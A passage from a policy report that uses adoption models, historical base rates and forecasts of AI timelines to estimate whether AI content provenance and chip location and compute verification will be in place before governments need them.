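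A stand-alone benefit of 6 lowers the threshold to (10 − 6) ÷ 40, or 10%. If the stand-alone benefit exceeds the cost, the technology can spread without a push.

Ozment and Schechter used a logarithmic curve instead of this straight line, because the first few partners usually add more value than the last few. With a maximum benefit of 4 and a cost of 1, the threshold is 25% with the straight line and about 3% with their curve, so the model is more useful for comparing strategies than for predicting the threshold. Chan, Dash and colleagues (2006), in *Modeling Adoptability of Secure BGP Protocols*, used a similar rule to simulate which internet providers would switch to more secure routing.

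Each strategy for passing the adoption threshold changes a different part of the formula. Free certificates from Let's Encrypt lowered the cost. Bundling a technology with something useful raises the stand-alone benefit. A group that agrees to adopt together raises the share of adopters all at once.

The formula also helps explain why so many technologies ended up in narrower roles. Inside one company, a manager can take adoption from zero to 100% with a single order. Companies first bought fax machines to connect their own offices. SSH, a secure way to control a distant computer, also spread mainly inside organisations. Its commands worked much like the ones they replaced, and administrators already feared password theft.

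Fax machines then spread to everyone else, but technologies that succeed inside organisations do not always spread beyond them. IPsec, a standard for encrypting any internet traffic, mostly stayed in private company networks because its use there gave outsiders no reason to adopt it. Similarly, employers that use remote attestation to check their own laptops give a bank no reason to check its customers' computers.

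Signatures face a further obstacle because an unsigned message is not necessarily a forgery. In Ozment and Schechter's example, Bob receives an unsigned email that appears to come from Alice. He can conclude that it is forged only if he knows she signs all her mail. If he accepts unsigned mail, he gains little from checking signatures, but if he rejects it, he cuts himself off from everyone who does not sign.

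The simplified model can include this cost. Suppose rejecting unsigned mail costs Bob 40 when nobody signs, and the cost falls in proportion as more people sign. With the same cost and benefit as before and no stand-alone benefit, his net gain is

40f − 10 − 40(1 − f) = 80f − 50

This is positive only if more than 62.5% of people sign, compared with 25% before.

Ozment and Schechter proposed that each domain publish a signed statement that it uses authentication. A recipient could then reject unsigned mail from those domains and still accept it from everyone else. They expected DNSSEC to carry these statements. DMARC later did much the same for email without requiring DNSSEC.

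### Success factors from internet standards

Thaler and Aboba reached similar conclusions from case studies. They found that the two most important factors in a protocol's early success were meeting a real need and benefiting early adopters even if the rest of the internet did not support it. They also advised that the organisations that have to install or manage a protocol should gain the most from it.

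Technical quality mattered much less at first. WEP, an early encryption system for Wi-Fi, used its cipher badly but became popular. Each network's owner could turn it on independently, and there was no alternative. By contrast, multicast, a method for sending one stream to many receivers, failed to spread between networks despite its efficiency. Every router along the way had to support it, but the benefit went mainly to the applications.

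A later document from the same board, *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (Thaler, 2017), explains that a company may delay a change that could break its service for some customers and send them to a competitor. The Internet Society reduced this fear for IPv6 by organizing World IPv6 Launch, in which competitors switched it on in the same period. This helped, but IPv6 still spread slowly.

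Thaler also recommends that anyone planning a transition explain what each party stands to gain, and warns that wishful thinking can distort these explanations. Microsoft's plan for Palladium arguably suffered from wishful thinking, since it depended on software companies rewriting their programs for a market that did not yet exist.

### Whether mandates solve the problem

A mandate with a large enough fine makes adoption worthwhile even for the first adopter, so it should in theory solve the critical-mass problem. Privacy signals provide some evidence for this, since few websites acted on Do Not Track, while Global Privacy Control has California's law behind it.

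A mandate can also bind the wrong party. The US required other countries to issue passports with signed chips, but it did not require its own border agency to check the signatures.

The US government's attempts to set computer security standards have a longer record. Stewart Baker, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, traces the idea of setting standards and testing systems against them to the 1960s, when several people began to share one computer and defence and intelligence agencies worried that ordinary users would see classified data. Baker considers this approach the closest thing to an answer so far, but "at best a partial success".

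The best-known of these standards was the Orange Book, which the Department of Defense published in 1983. It graded commercial systems from D, the lowest class, to A1. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, recounts that officials expected companies to start at C2, a modest level with audit logs and file access controls, and then move up to classes that could keep secret data from users without clearance.

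Companies soon disagreed with the government's evaluators about what the rules meant. An early draft of the rules had named an IBM product as a candidate for a C2 rating, but evaluators gave it only the lower C1. Evaluators also demanded design documents that many companies had never written. Most commercial customers did not want the stronger controls, and even government demand for them was weak.

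In 1987 the government required agencies that handled national security information to use class C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". Companies completed two evaluations in 1987, six in 1992 and 17 in 1994, so the mandate probably worked, though later than planned. But companies largely stopped at the required minimum. Only 15 of the 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998 were for class B2 or above, and some of those were repeat evaluations of the same product.

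Lipner calls the effort a failure if the goal was to produce many highly secure systems, but more of a success if it was to get basic controls into ordinary products. Even that success is uncertain, because companies might have added those controls anyway. By the late 1990s, evaluated products also held up no better than others against people looking for security holes.

In *Computer Security Standards Aren't Scoring In The Commercial World*, Schneier (2001) blamed the standards' poor commercial uptake on expensive testing, the small number of laboratories, and grades that did not suit civilian customers. In *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, Choi (2025) argues that the failure of federal software standards in the 1970s and 1980s led NIST to retreat to voluntary frameworks without concrete measures of success.

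Mandates have worked better elsewhere, but they need enforcement. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), compares US security rules for industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It finds that rules work less well if the overseer lacks authority or staff, the requirements are poor, nobody checks compliance properly or the penalties are weak.

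Some electricity companies did not follow their industry's voluntary standards, and in 2005 Congress added penalties. The US health privacy law has covered its industry from the start, but it applies to more than a million organisations, and at one point only 60 investigators enforced it. Regulators mostly let these organisations assess themselves, and found widespread violations when they began auditing a sample. Audits of defence contractors in 2019 uncovered similar problems with self-assessment. Mitch and colleagues could not determine which approach produced the best security, because companies publish too little about their performance.

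Laws can also fix a technical format too early. The EU's INSPIRE Directive of 2007 set detailed rules for sharing environmental data, which suited fixed datasets but clashed with live sensors. *Learning from Past Successes and Failures to Guide AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Netherlands had to build costly software to bridge the gap. But waiting can leave countries with incompatible systems to reconcile. Twenty nations avoided this by agreeing on telegraph standards in 1865, while the network was still growing.

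### Where the AI proposals stand

The two AI proposals get quite different answers to the five questions.

| Question | Content Credentials | Chip location verification |
|---|---|---|
| Does the first adopter gain alone? | A little, if a photographer needs to defend a picture | Yes for the government, which learns something from each chip |
| Does the payer benefit? | Mostly no | Mostly no, unless the software also helps customers run their chips |
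| Does it work without user action? | Yes for many AI generators, no for some cameras | No, because the owner must keep the chip connected |
| Can a gatekeeper refuse? | Platforms could, but at a high cost | Yes, NVIDIA and US export officials can block sales |
| Does the law bind those in control? | Partly, in the EU and California | Not yet, though a bill is close to passing |

Location verification barely depends on critical mass, since a timed reply from one chip in Malaysia is useful even if no other chip replies. It is hard to get adopted because the government gets the benefit while chip makers and their customers bear the cost. Certificate Transparency had the same mismatch, which Google overcame by using Chrome to threaten certificate authorities' sales. A similar threat would work less well on a smuggler's shell company, which has less to lose.

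Content Credentials depend much more on other adopters. A newspaper that rejected every unsigned photograph would lose nearly all its pictures. Labelling AI-generated pictures is easier, because a platform can label the marked ones without rejecting the rest.

Both proposals could be easier to adopt than most earlier technologies because they involve few companies. Mitch and colleagues make this point about AI developers, who are few enough that rules could be tailored to each one. A regulator can oversee a few chip makers and large platforms much more easily than a million health care organisations. A decision by NVIDIA would cover many of the chips that smugglers want, and a few platforms decide whether billions of people see a label.

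When a few companies dominate a market, their decisions take effect faster, including decisions to drop a technology, as Microsoft did with Palladium and Google did with fact-check labels. A large company can also resist a mandate more effectively than a small one, as NVIDIA did in Congress in 2025.

Fast hardware turnover is a more reliable advantage. If every new chip carried a location check, older chips would soon provide only a small share of the world's computing power. Turnover helps less with cameras, because photographers can keep using old ones for many years.

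If the Commerce Department lets exporters vouch for their own compliance under the Chip Security Act, it will repeat the arrangement that failed with health care organisations and defence contractors.

### Factors chosen after the outcomes

The five questions may fit the past because they were chosen with the outcomes already known. Five yes-or-no questions allow 32 combinations of answers, more than the 19 technologies in the table, and answers such as "partly" leave even more room for judgment. This makes it easy to find a pattern even in random outcomes. Thaler and Aboba acknowledge that some of their success factors also appear in failed designs.

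The answers also depend on the date. HTTPS would have looked much more like a failure in 2006, when no browser penalised unencrypted sites and few site owners saw a reason to pay for a certificate.

Gatekeepers' rules may be a result of adoption as well as a cause. Browser makers, for example, began warning about unencrypted pages only when HTTPS was already common. In the model, as non-adopters become fewer, gatekeepers lose less by refusing them. Google also had a large role in four of the seven successes, through Chrome, Gmail and its search engine, so the table may partly show that technologies spread when Google supports them.

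The first two questions are easier to defend because Ozment and Schechter, and Thaler and Aboba, had published similar ideas by 2008, and DNSSEC's slow progress since then fits those ideas. But Certificate Transparency spread quickly even though it gave certification authorities no benefit. The theory could explain this by counting the threat that Chrome would reject their certificates as an incentive, but it would predict very little if it could be stretched to fit every exception.

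The AI proposals are a fairer test of the five questions, because nobody yet knows how they will turn out. If gatekeepers matter most, NVIDIA's regular customers will run location checks even if Congress drops the Chip Security Act, and camera credentials will stay rare on news sites, because no gatekeeper forces those sites to preserve them. If the reverse happens, the questions are a poor guide to adoption.

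## Estimating whether AI safety infrastructure arrives before it is needed

Planners usually estimate when a new system will arrive by adding up the remaining work. Reference class forecasting starts instead from how similar past projects turned out, including abandoned ones. This makes it a useful check on estimates for AI provenance and compute verification, since many of the people who know these proposals best also want them to succeed.

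### How reference class forecasting works

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the idea in 1979. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells Kahneman's story about a team writing a new curriculum for Israeli high schools. Each member wrote down how long the job would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. He said about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also thought his own team was slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later, but schools rarely used the result.

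The team's first estimates were an inside view, based on the details of the project, while the expert's second answer was an outside view, based on what had happened to other teams. In Flyvbjerg's three-step version of the outside view, a forecaster chooses a class of past projects, works out how their outcomes were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution.

Reference class forecasting is meant to correct for optimism and for deliberate understatement of costs by people who want funding. Flyvbjerg reports that rail projects cost an average of 44.7% more than forecast, whereas honest random errors would have averaged out near zero. He also reports that forecasts for transport projects had not improved in 70 years. The British government decided in 2004 to use the method for large transport projects.

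*The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* quotes Kahneman as calling reference class forecasting "the single most important piece of advice" for improving accuracy. Flyvbjerg had used the same phrase in 2006, so the quotation may not be an independent endorsement.

Better evidence comes from *Reference class forecasting*, by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, which reviewed 61 articles and found mostly positive results. In a study of 420 Turkish building projects, for example, the method improved cost forecasts. But Iceland's road agency had little to gain because its forecasts were already good, and a long study of one large Danish project found no improvement. A study of 57 hydropower projects found that the method would have stopped some bad dams but also some worthwhile ones. A pessimistic base rate could likewise lead governments to abandon a technology that would have worked.

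Most of these studies concern the construction costs of projects such as dams, which don't depend on adoption by millions of people. Flyvbjerg also acknowledges that a suitable reference class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies. A broad class includes many projects that differ from the new one, but narrowing it may leave too few for a reliable estimate. Some researchers therefore start with the base rate and adjust it using evidence about the particular project. In one simulation that Cantarelli and colleagues describe, this approach produced smaller errors than using either the base rate or the project evidence alone.

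### A base rate from twelve technologies

Twelve technologies from the earlier sections can serve as a rough reference class. The table counts how many filled their promised role and how many filled at least a narrower one.

| Technology | Promised role | Reached it? | Reached at least a narrower role? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal certificates | Prove who is writing, signing or paying | No | Yes, in closed groups |
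| Copy control | Stop piracy | No | Yes, in film streaming |
| Trusted computing on PCs | Let strangers trust a computer | No | Yes, in disk encryption |
| Web labels | Make web pages more reliable | No | Yes, in search results |
| Blockchain identity | Replace central identity providers | No | No |
| HTTPS | Secure the connection to a website | Yes | Yes |
| Certificate Transparency | Expose false website certificates | Yes | Yes |
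| US chip cards | Stop counterfeit cards in shops | Yes | Yes |
| DKIM | Show which domain sent an email | Yes | Yes |
| Signed internet routes (RPKI) | Stop networks from claiming others' addresses | Unfinished | Yes, against accidents |
| E-passport signatures | Let border officers detect altered chips | Unfinished | Yes, at the US border |
| DNSSEC | Stop false answers from the internet's address directory | Unfinished | Unfinished |

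Simple percentages are misleading with so few cases. None of the first five technologies reached its promised role, but this does not mean that the next one has no chance. A common correction adds half a success and half a failure to the count:

estimated rate = (k + 0.5) ÷ (n + 1)

Here k is the number of successes and n the number of cases. For the five stalled technologies, the result is 0.5 ÷ 6, or 8%. For all twelve, it is 4.5 ÷ 13, or 35%, if the three unfinished technologies count as failures.

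These three cases should not count as failures, because some may still succeed late, as e-passport checks at the US border did. Leaving out all three raises the rate to 45%, which is probably too high because it excludes some of the slowest cases. The table shows how much these choices change the rate.

| Cases counted | Successes | Cases | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five stalled technologies, promised role | 0 | 5 | 8% |
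| All twelve, with certificates and labels each split into three | 4 | 16 | 26% |
| All twelve, unfinished ones counted as failures | 4 | 12 | 35% |
| Only the nine with a settled outcome | 4 | 9 | 45% |
| All twelve, if the unfinished ones succeed | 7 | 12 | 58% |
| All twelve, at least a narrower role | 10 | 12 | 81% |

The second row splits certificates into email, contracts and card payments, and labels into content ratings, privacy policies and Do Not Track. This split lowers the rate from 35% to 26%, even though the technologies are the same.

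The lowest figure is also weak evidence. If such technologies succeeded 30% of the time, five in a row would still fail 17% of the time (0.7^5). The twelve technologies are also not a random sample. A starting estimate of around 25% for a technology filling its promised role seems reasonable, but anything from 10% to 45% would be defensible. The figure for a narrower role is much higher under almost any way of counting.

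These rates leave out how long success takes. HTTPS, Certificate Transparency and US chip cards took 17, 5 and 22 years to pass half of their markets. That is three arrivals in a combined 44 years, or about 7% a year. RPKI has so far spent 14 years, and DNSSEC and e-passport signatures 21 years each, without fully reaching their promised roles. Adding these 56 years gives three arrivals in 100 years, or 3% a year. DKIM is left out because it has no clear date for passing half. Including the stalled technologies would reduce the rate further.

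### When provenance becomes necessary

Provenance infrastructure for AI-generated video already seems to be needed. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that by 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI ahead of the 2026 US midterm elections. More than 70% of them did not disclose the use of AI. Spending on the videos exceeded $137 million, compared with less than $50,000 that the group found in the 2024 campaigns.

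The need also grew quickly during the campaign. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) had listed 164 such ads by 4 September, five weeks earlier. Some of the increase may be older ads that the researchers found later. Goldin's *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that state disclosure laws did not solve the problem.

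Some of the undisclosed videos were not deceptive because they used AI for ordinary stock footage, such as a handshake. But an advertisement for Ken Paxton, a Republican Senate candidate in Texas, showed an AI-generated version of his opponent giving a speech the opponent never gave. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the project, told Rogelberg that false claims can influence voters even when they recognise a video as AI.

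This weakens the case for provenance labels, because a label only tells viewers what some of them already know. The researchers also identified these 220 videos without any widely used system of signed records. Signatures would matter more for videos that nobody recognises as AI, which are not in the count.

### When verifying chips becomes necessary

Location checks for export control are already overdue, since smugglers have been evading the American restrictions for years. It is less clear when compute verification will be needed. Governments will need it when they agree to limit AI development, or when they would agree if they could check on one another. Forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive can serve as a rough estimate of that date, because such systems would give governments a stronger reason to negotiate.

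OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, had expected this to take much longer only months earlier.

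Other forecasters disagree widely. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows development.

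On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. If governments met that deadline, they would need some way to check compliance by late 2027. Company targets and political deadlines are not forecasts, though, and both often slip.

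### A race between arrival and need

A simple model compares how fast a technology is likely to arrive with how soon people are likely to need it. Let h be its yearly rate of arrival and n the yearly rate at which the need arises. If both rates stay constant,

chance that the technology arrives first = h ÷ (h + n)

Suppose h is 0.05 and n is 0.2. In 100 years of waiting, the infrastructure would arrive first 5 times and the need would arise first 20 times, on average, so the chance that the infrastructure arrives first is 5 in 25, or 20%. If h is 0.3 and n is still 0.2, that chance rises to 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60%.

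The lower value of h means an average wait of 20 years and lies between the 3% and 7% rates from the historical cases. The higher value means an average wait of just over three years, about as long as American shops took to pass 50% adoption after the card networks changed who paid for fraud.

The forecasts of advanced AI can supply values for n. If the chance of an event within t years is p, the equivalent constant annual rate is −ln(1 − p) ÷ t. Erdil's forecast of 20% over about 2.1 years gives 0.223 ÷ 2.1, or about 0.11 per year.

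| Forecast used as the date of need | n | Arrives first if h = 0.05 | Arrives first if h = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano: 1 in 3 within a year | 0.41 | 11% | 42% |
| Kokotajlo: at least 50% before 2029 | 0.33 | 13% | 48% |
| Middle value: 50% by about mid-2030 | 0.20 | 20% | 60% |
| Erdil: 20% before 2029 | 0.11 | 31% | 73% |
| Erdil: 50% by 2040, for full automation | 0.05 | 50% | 86% |

At the slow historical pace, the technology would probably arrive too late in every row except the last, where it has an even chance of arriving in time. Erdil appears twice because his two forecasts concern different events and no constant rate fits both.

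In the model, every technology eventually arrives. If half never do in reality, the chances in the table halve, so the 20% and 60% in the middle row become 10% and 30%.

It also assumes that the technology could arrive tomorrow, which is wrong for anything that still needs years of development. Suppose the technology cannot arrive for three years and then arrives at a rate of 0.3. With n at 0.2, there is a 55% chance that the need has not arisen by the end of those three years. The technology then arrives first in 60% of the remaining cases, so its overall chance of arriving before it is needed is 0.55 × 0.60, or 33%.

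### How long verification of computation might take

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 proposed mechanisms by how close they are to working. The ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. A counter built into the chip to measure its computation would take 18 months to four years to develop, according to an estimate Ansari cites, and four more years to spread widely. If companies started now, the counter would be in wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Replacing old chips quickly could shorten the second stage.

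Some simpler tools exist. NVIDIA's H100 chips already count the operations they perform, but the counters were designed for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone determined to cheat. Software that analyses power use and network traffic has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested it on operators who disguise their work.

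Waiting could also make the job harder. The mechanisms depend on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, and Ansari expects that concentration to weaken in about the time it would take to develop them.

Retrofitted devices could be ready sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, November 2024) estimated that a secure processor attached to existing chips would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. A project begun then would have finished between late 2026 and late 2027, but such devices are still mostly at the design stage. The estimate may have been right about the engineering, but it assumed strong political support, which has not appeared.

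Their estimate of two to four years for timed location checks has held up better than their estimate for the secure processor. NVIDIA announced its requirement for foreign cloud companies almost exactly two years later, although its customers collect the evidence themselves. The difference fits the outside view, since one company could order the location checks, while rival governments would have to agree on the secure processor. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) still describes AI verification as a research agenda that has "recently emerged".

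### What forecasters expected of provenance

Published forecasts offer another check, at least for provenance. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, or Twitter enable digital provenance* (2023) asked whether any of those platforms would let users view signed records of origin, or similar records, by the end of 2023. The final forecast from 148 people was a 3% chance, and no platform did so by then.

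RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the New York Times, CBC, or BBC announce that they will* covered a more demanding step. All three news organisations belonged to C2PA, and the question would have resolved yes if any one of them had required provenance records for new pictures in just one section or region. The crowd gave this a 4% chance by the end of May 2024, and it did not happen.

In *Will these AI labs launch a mechanism to enable users to understand*, the forecasting site Metaculus asked whether, before July 2024, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic would each let users find out if content came from their AI. All five answers were no.

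These seven outcomes support scepticism about short deadlines. They give less reason to doubt longer ones, because Google's detector has since opened to everyone and several platforms now label much of the AI content they receive. California's and Europe's requirements to mark AI content also began long after the questions closed.

### Four estimates

The estimates below are judgments made for this report, not published forecasts. Each starts from the base rates and is adjusted for who controls adoption, what the law requires and how much engineering remains. The ranges cover the estimates that another reader could reasonably make from the same evidence.

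| Outcome | Deadline | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least four of Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube correctly label 80% of test posts from major AI generators | End of 2028 | 65% | 45–80% |
| At least a quarter of adults in the US or the EU regularly check provenance records before trusting news pictures | End of 2030 | 5% | 2–10% |
| Most advanced AI chips newly exported by US companies undergo location checks that go beyond the company's word, with results available to the US government | End of 2028 | 60% | 40–80% |
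| The US and China can both verify, by technical means they trust, that the other is respecting a limit on large-scale AI training | End of 2030 | 5% | 1–15% |

#### Labels on major platforms

Labelling is a narrower role, and 81% of comparable technologies reached a role of that kind. Also, only a few companies need to act. Many of the failures in Indicator's March audit were fixable, and California's duty on platforms takes effect in January.

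The estimate is lower than 81% because meeting the target would require at least one of the two worst performers in March, Instagram and TikTok, to improve greatly. The test leaves out generators that add no mark.

#### Provenance that the public relies on

Public reliance is close to what promoters of provenance originally promised, so the estimate starts at around 25% or lower. Nearly everything specific to provenance lowers it further. IPTC found signed records on very few news images, and readers would have to learn to look for them, an effort few people made for email certificates.

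A phone maker could improve the odds by showing a clear warning beside unsigned news pictures, but most genuine pictures are unsigned, so people would see the warning constantly and learn to ignore it. Newsrooms are a more promising market because an editor can ask a photographer for the original file. The estimate excludes this use, which could become common even if readers never see a credential.

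#### Location checks on exported chips

The estimate for location checks comes from multiplying three rough chances. The Chip Security Act might have an 85% chance of becoming law. If it does, there may be an 80% chance that checks are running by the end of 2028, a year after the law's likely deadline. There may then be a 75% chance that the Commerce Department demands something stronger than a company's own statement. Together these give

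0.85 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.51

or 51%. NVIDIA's own requirement might produce a similar result in a fifth of the remaining cases, which adds about 10 percentage points.

The range is wide because each of the three figures is a judgment. If the first were 95% and the other two 90%, the product would be 77%. The estimate is for coverage, not success against smuggling. The independent network that CSET recommended is less likely to exist by 2028.

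#### Verification of computation

The 5% chance by the end of 2030 is lower than the 25% starting point because the 25% rate has no deadline. Chips with new counters would probably come too late. Retrofitted devices could be ready by late 2029 if a well-funded project started now, but the two governments would still have to inspect the design, install the devices and agree on a limit.

Baker and colleagues found a plausible way to address every problem they identified, which is why the upper end of the range is 15%.

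In the race model, a 5% chance over four years corresponds to an h of about 0.013. If n is 0.2, the chance that verification arrives before it is needed is 0.013 ÷ 0.213, or about 6%. Using Erdil's later date for full automation raises this to about 20%, so even on his timeline governments will probably want the technology before they have it.

### If a crisis speeds up adoption

In the race model, the infrastructure's arrival is independent of the need for it, but an emergency could make governments act much faster. Baker and colleagues cite the responses to the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as evidence that rivals can cooperate deeply and fairly quickly when a threat is large enough.

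Both examples also show that a fast response can be incomplete. Less than a year after the missile crisis, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. After the 2001 attacks, Congress passed the law that led to the e-passport requirement, but the signature checks came two decades later.

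A crisis can therefore help most with tools that are nearly ready. If it raises h from 0.05 to 0.3, the average wait after the crisis falls from 20 years to a little over three. A three-year wait might be acceptable for campaign videos, since the tools would still be useful in later elections, but it would be much less acceptable if the danger were an AI system that its developers could no longer control.

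This is an argument for funding development before anyone agrees to use the technology. A government that wants the option of a treaty in 2030 needs to know before then whether a tamper-resistant enclosure works.

### If AI speeds up the engineering

AI could also speed up the development of verification tools. Agents already complete large software projects, and they could help write firmware, search designs for flaws and attack prototypes. But faster AI progress would probably also mean the tools are needed sooner. If the rate at which the tools arrive (h) and the rate at which the need arises (n) both double, from 0.05 and 0.2 to 0.1 and 0.4, the chance that the tools arrive first is still 20%.

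AI would also speed up some stages more than others, because factories would still have to make the chips and governments would still have to accept them. Suppose AI made the research in Ansari's timetable three times faster, cutting development from between 18 months and four years to between six and 16 months. If deployment still took four years, the total would fall from between 5.5 and 8 years to between 4.5 and 5.3.

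Building software was seldom the main obstacle to provenance, and cheaper engineering gives platforms that delete credentials little new reason to keep them. Cheaper engineering could help smaller companies more, such as the makers of specialised newsroom software.

### If partial coverage is enough

The estimates would be higher if imperfect systems counted. Ansari would accept imperfect hardware even for treaties. Nuclear inspectors rely on seals and cameras that can be broken but reveal tampering, and AI hardware could work the same way.

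Inspectors, interviewers and whistleblowers can also fill some of the gaps. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately if governments let them in. If the table's fourth outcome allowed these methods in place of technical ones, its estimate would be several times higher, and most of the remaining uncertainty would be political.

The coverage a system needs depends on how much harm a single failure does. Suppose a system catches 80% of violations. A smuggler who sends ten separate shipments would lose about eight, and the two that get through would be tolerable for export control. But a country that secretly trains one dangerous model would have a one in five chance of escaping detection, and its rivals might not accept that risk.
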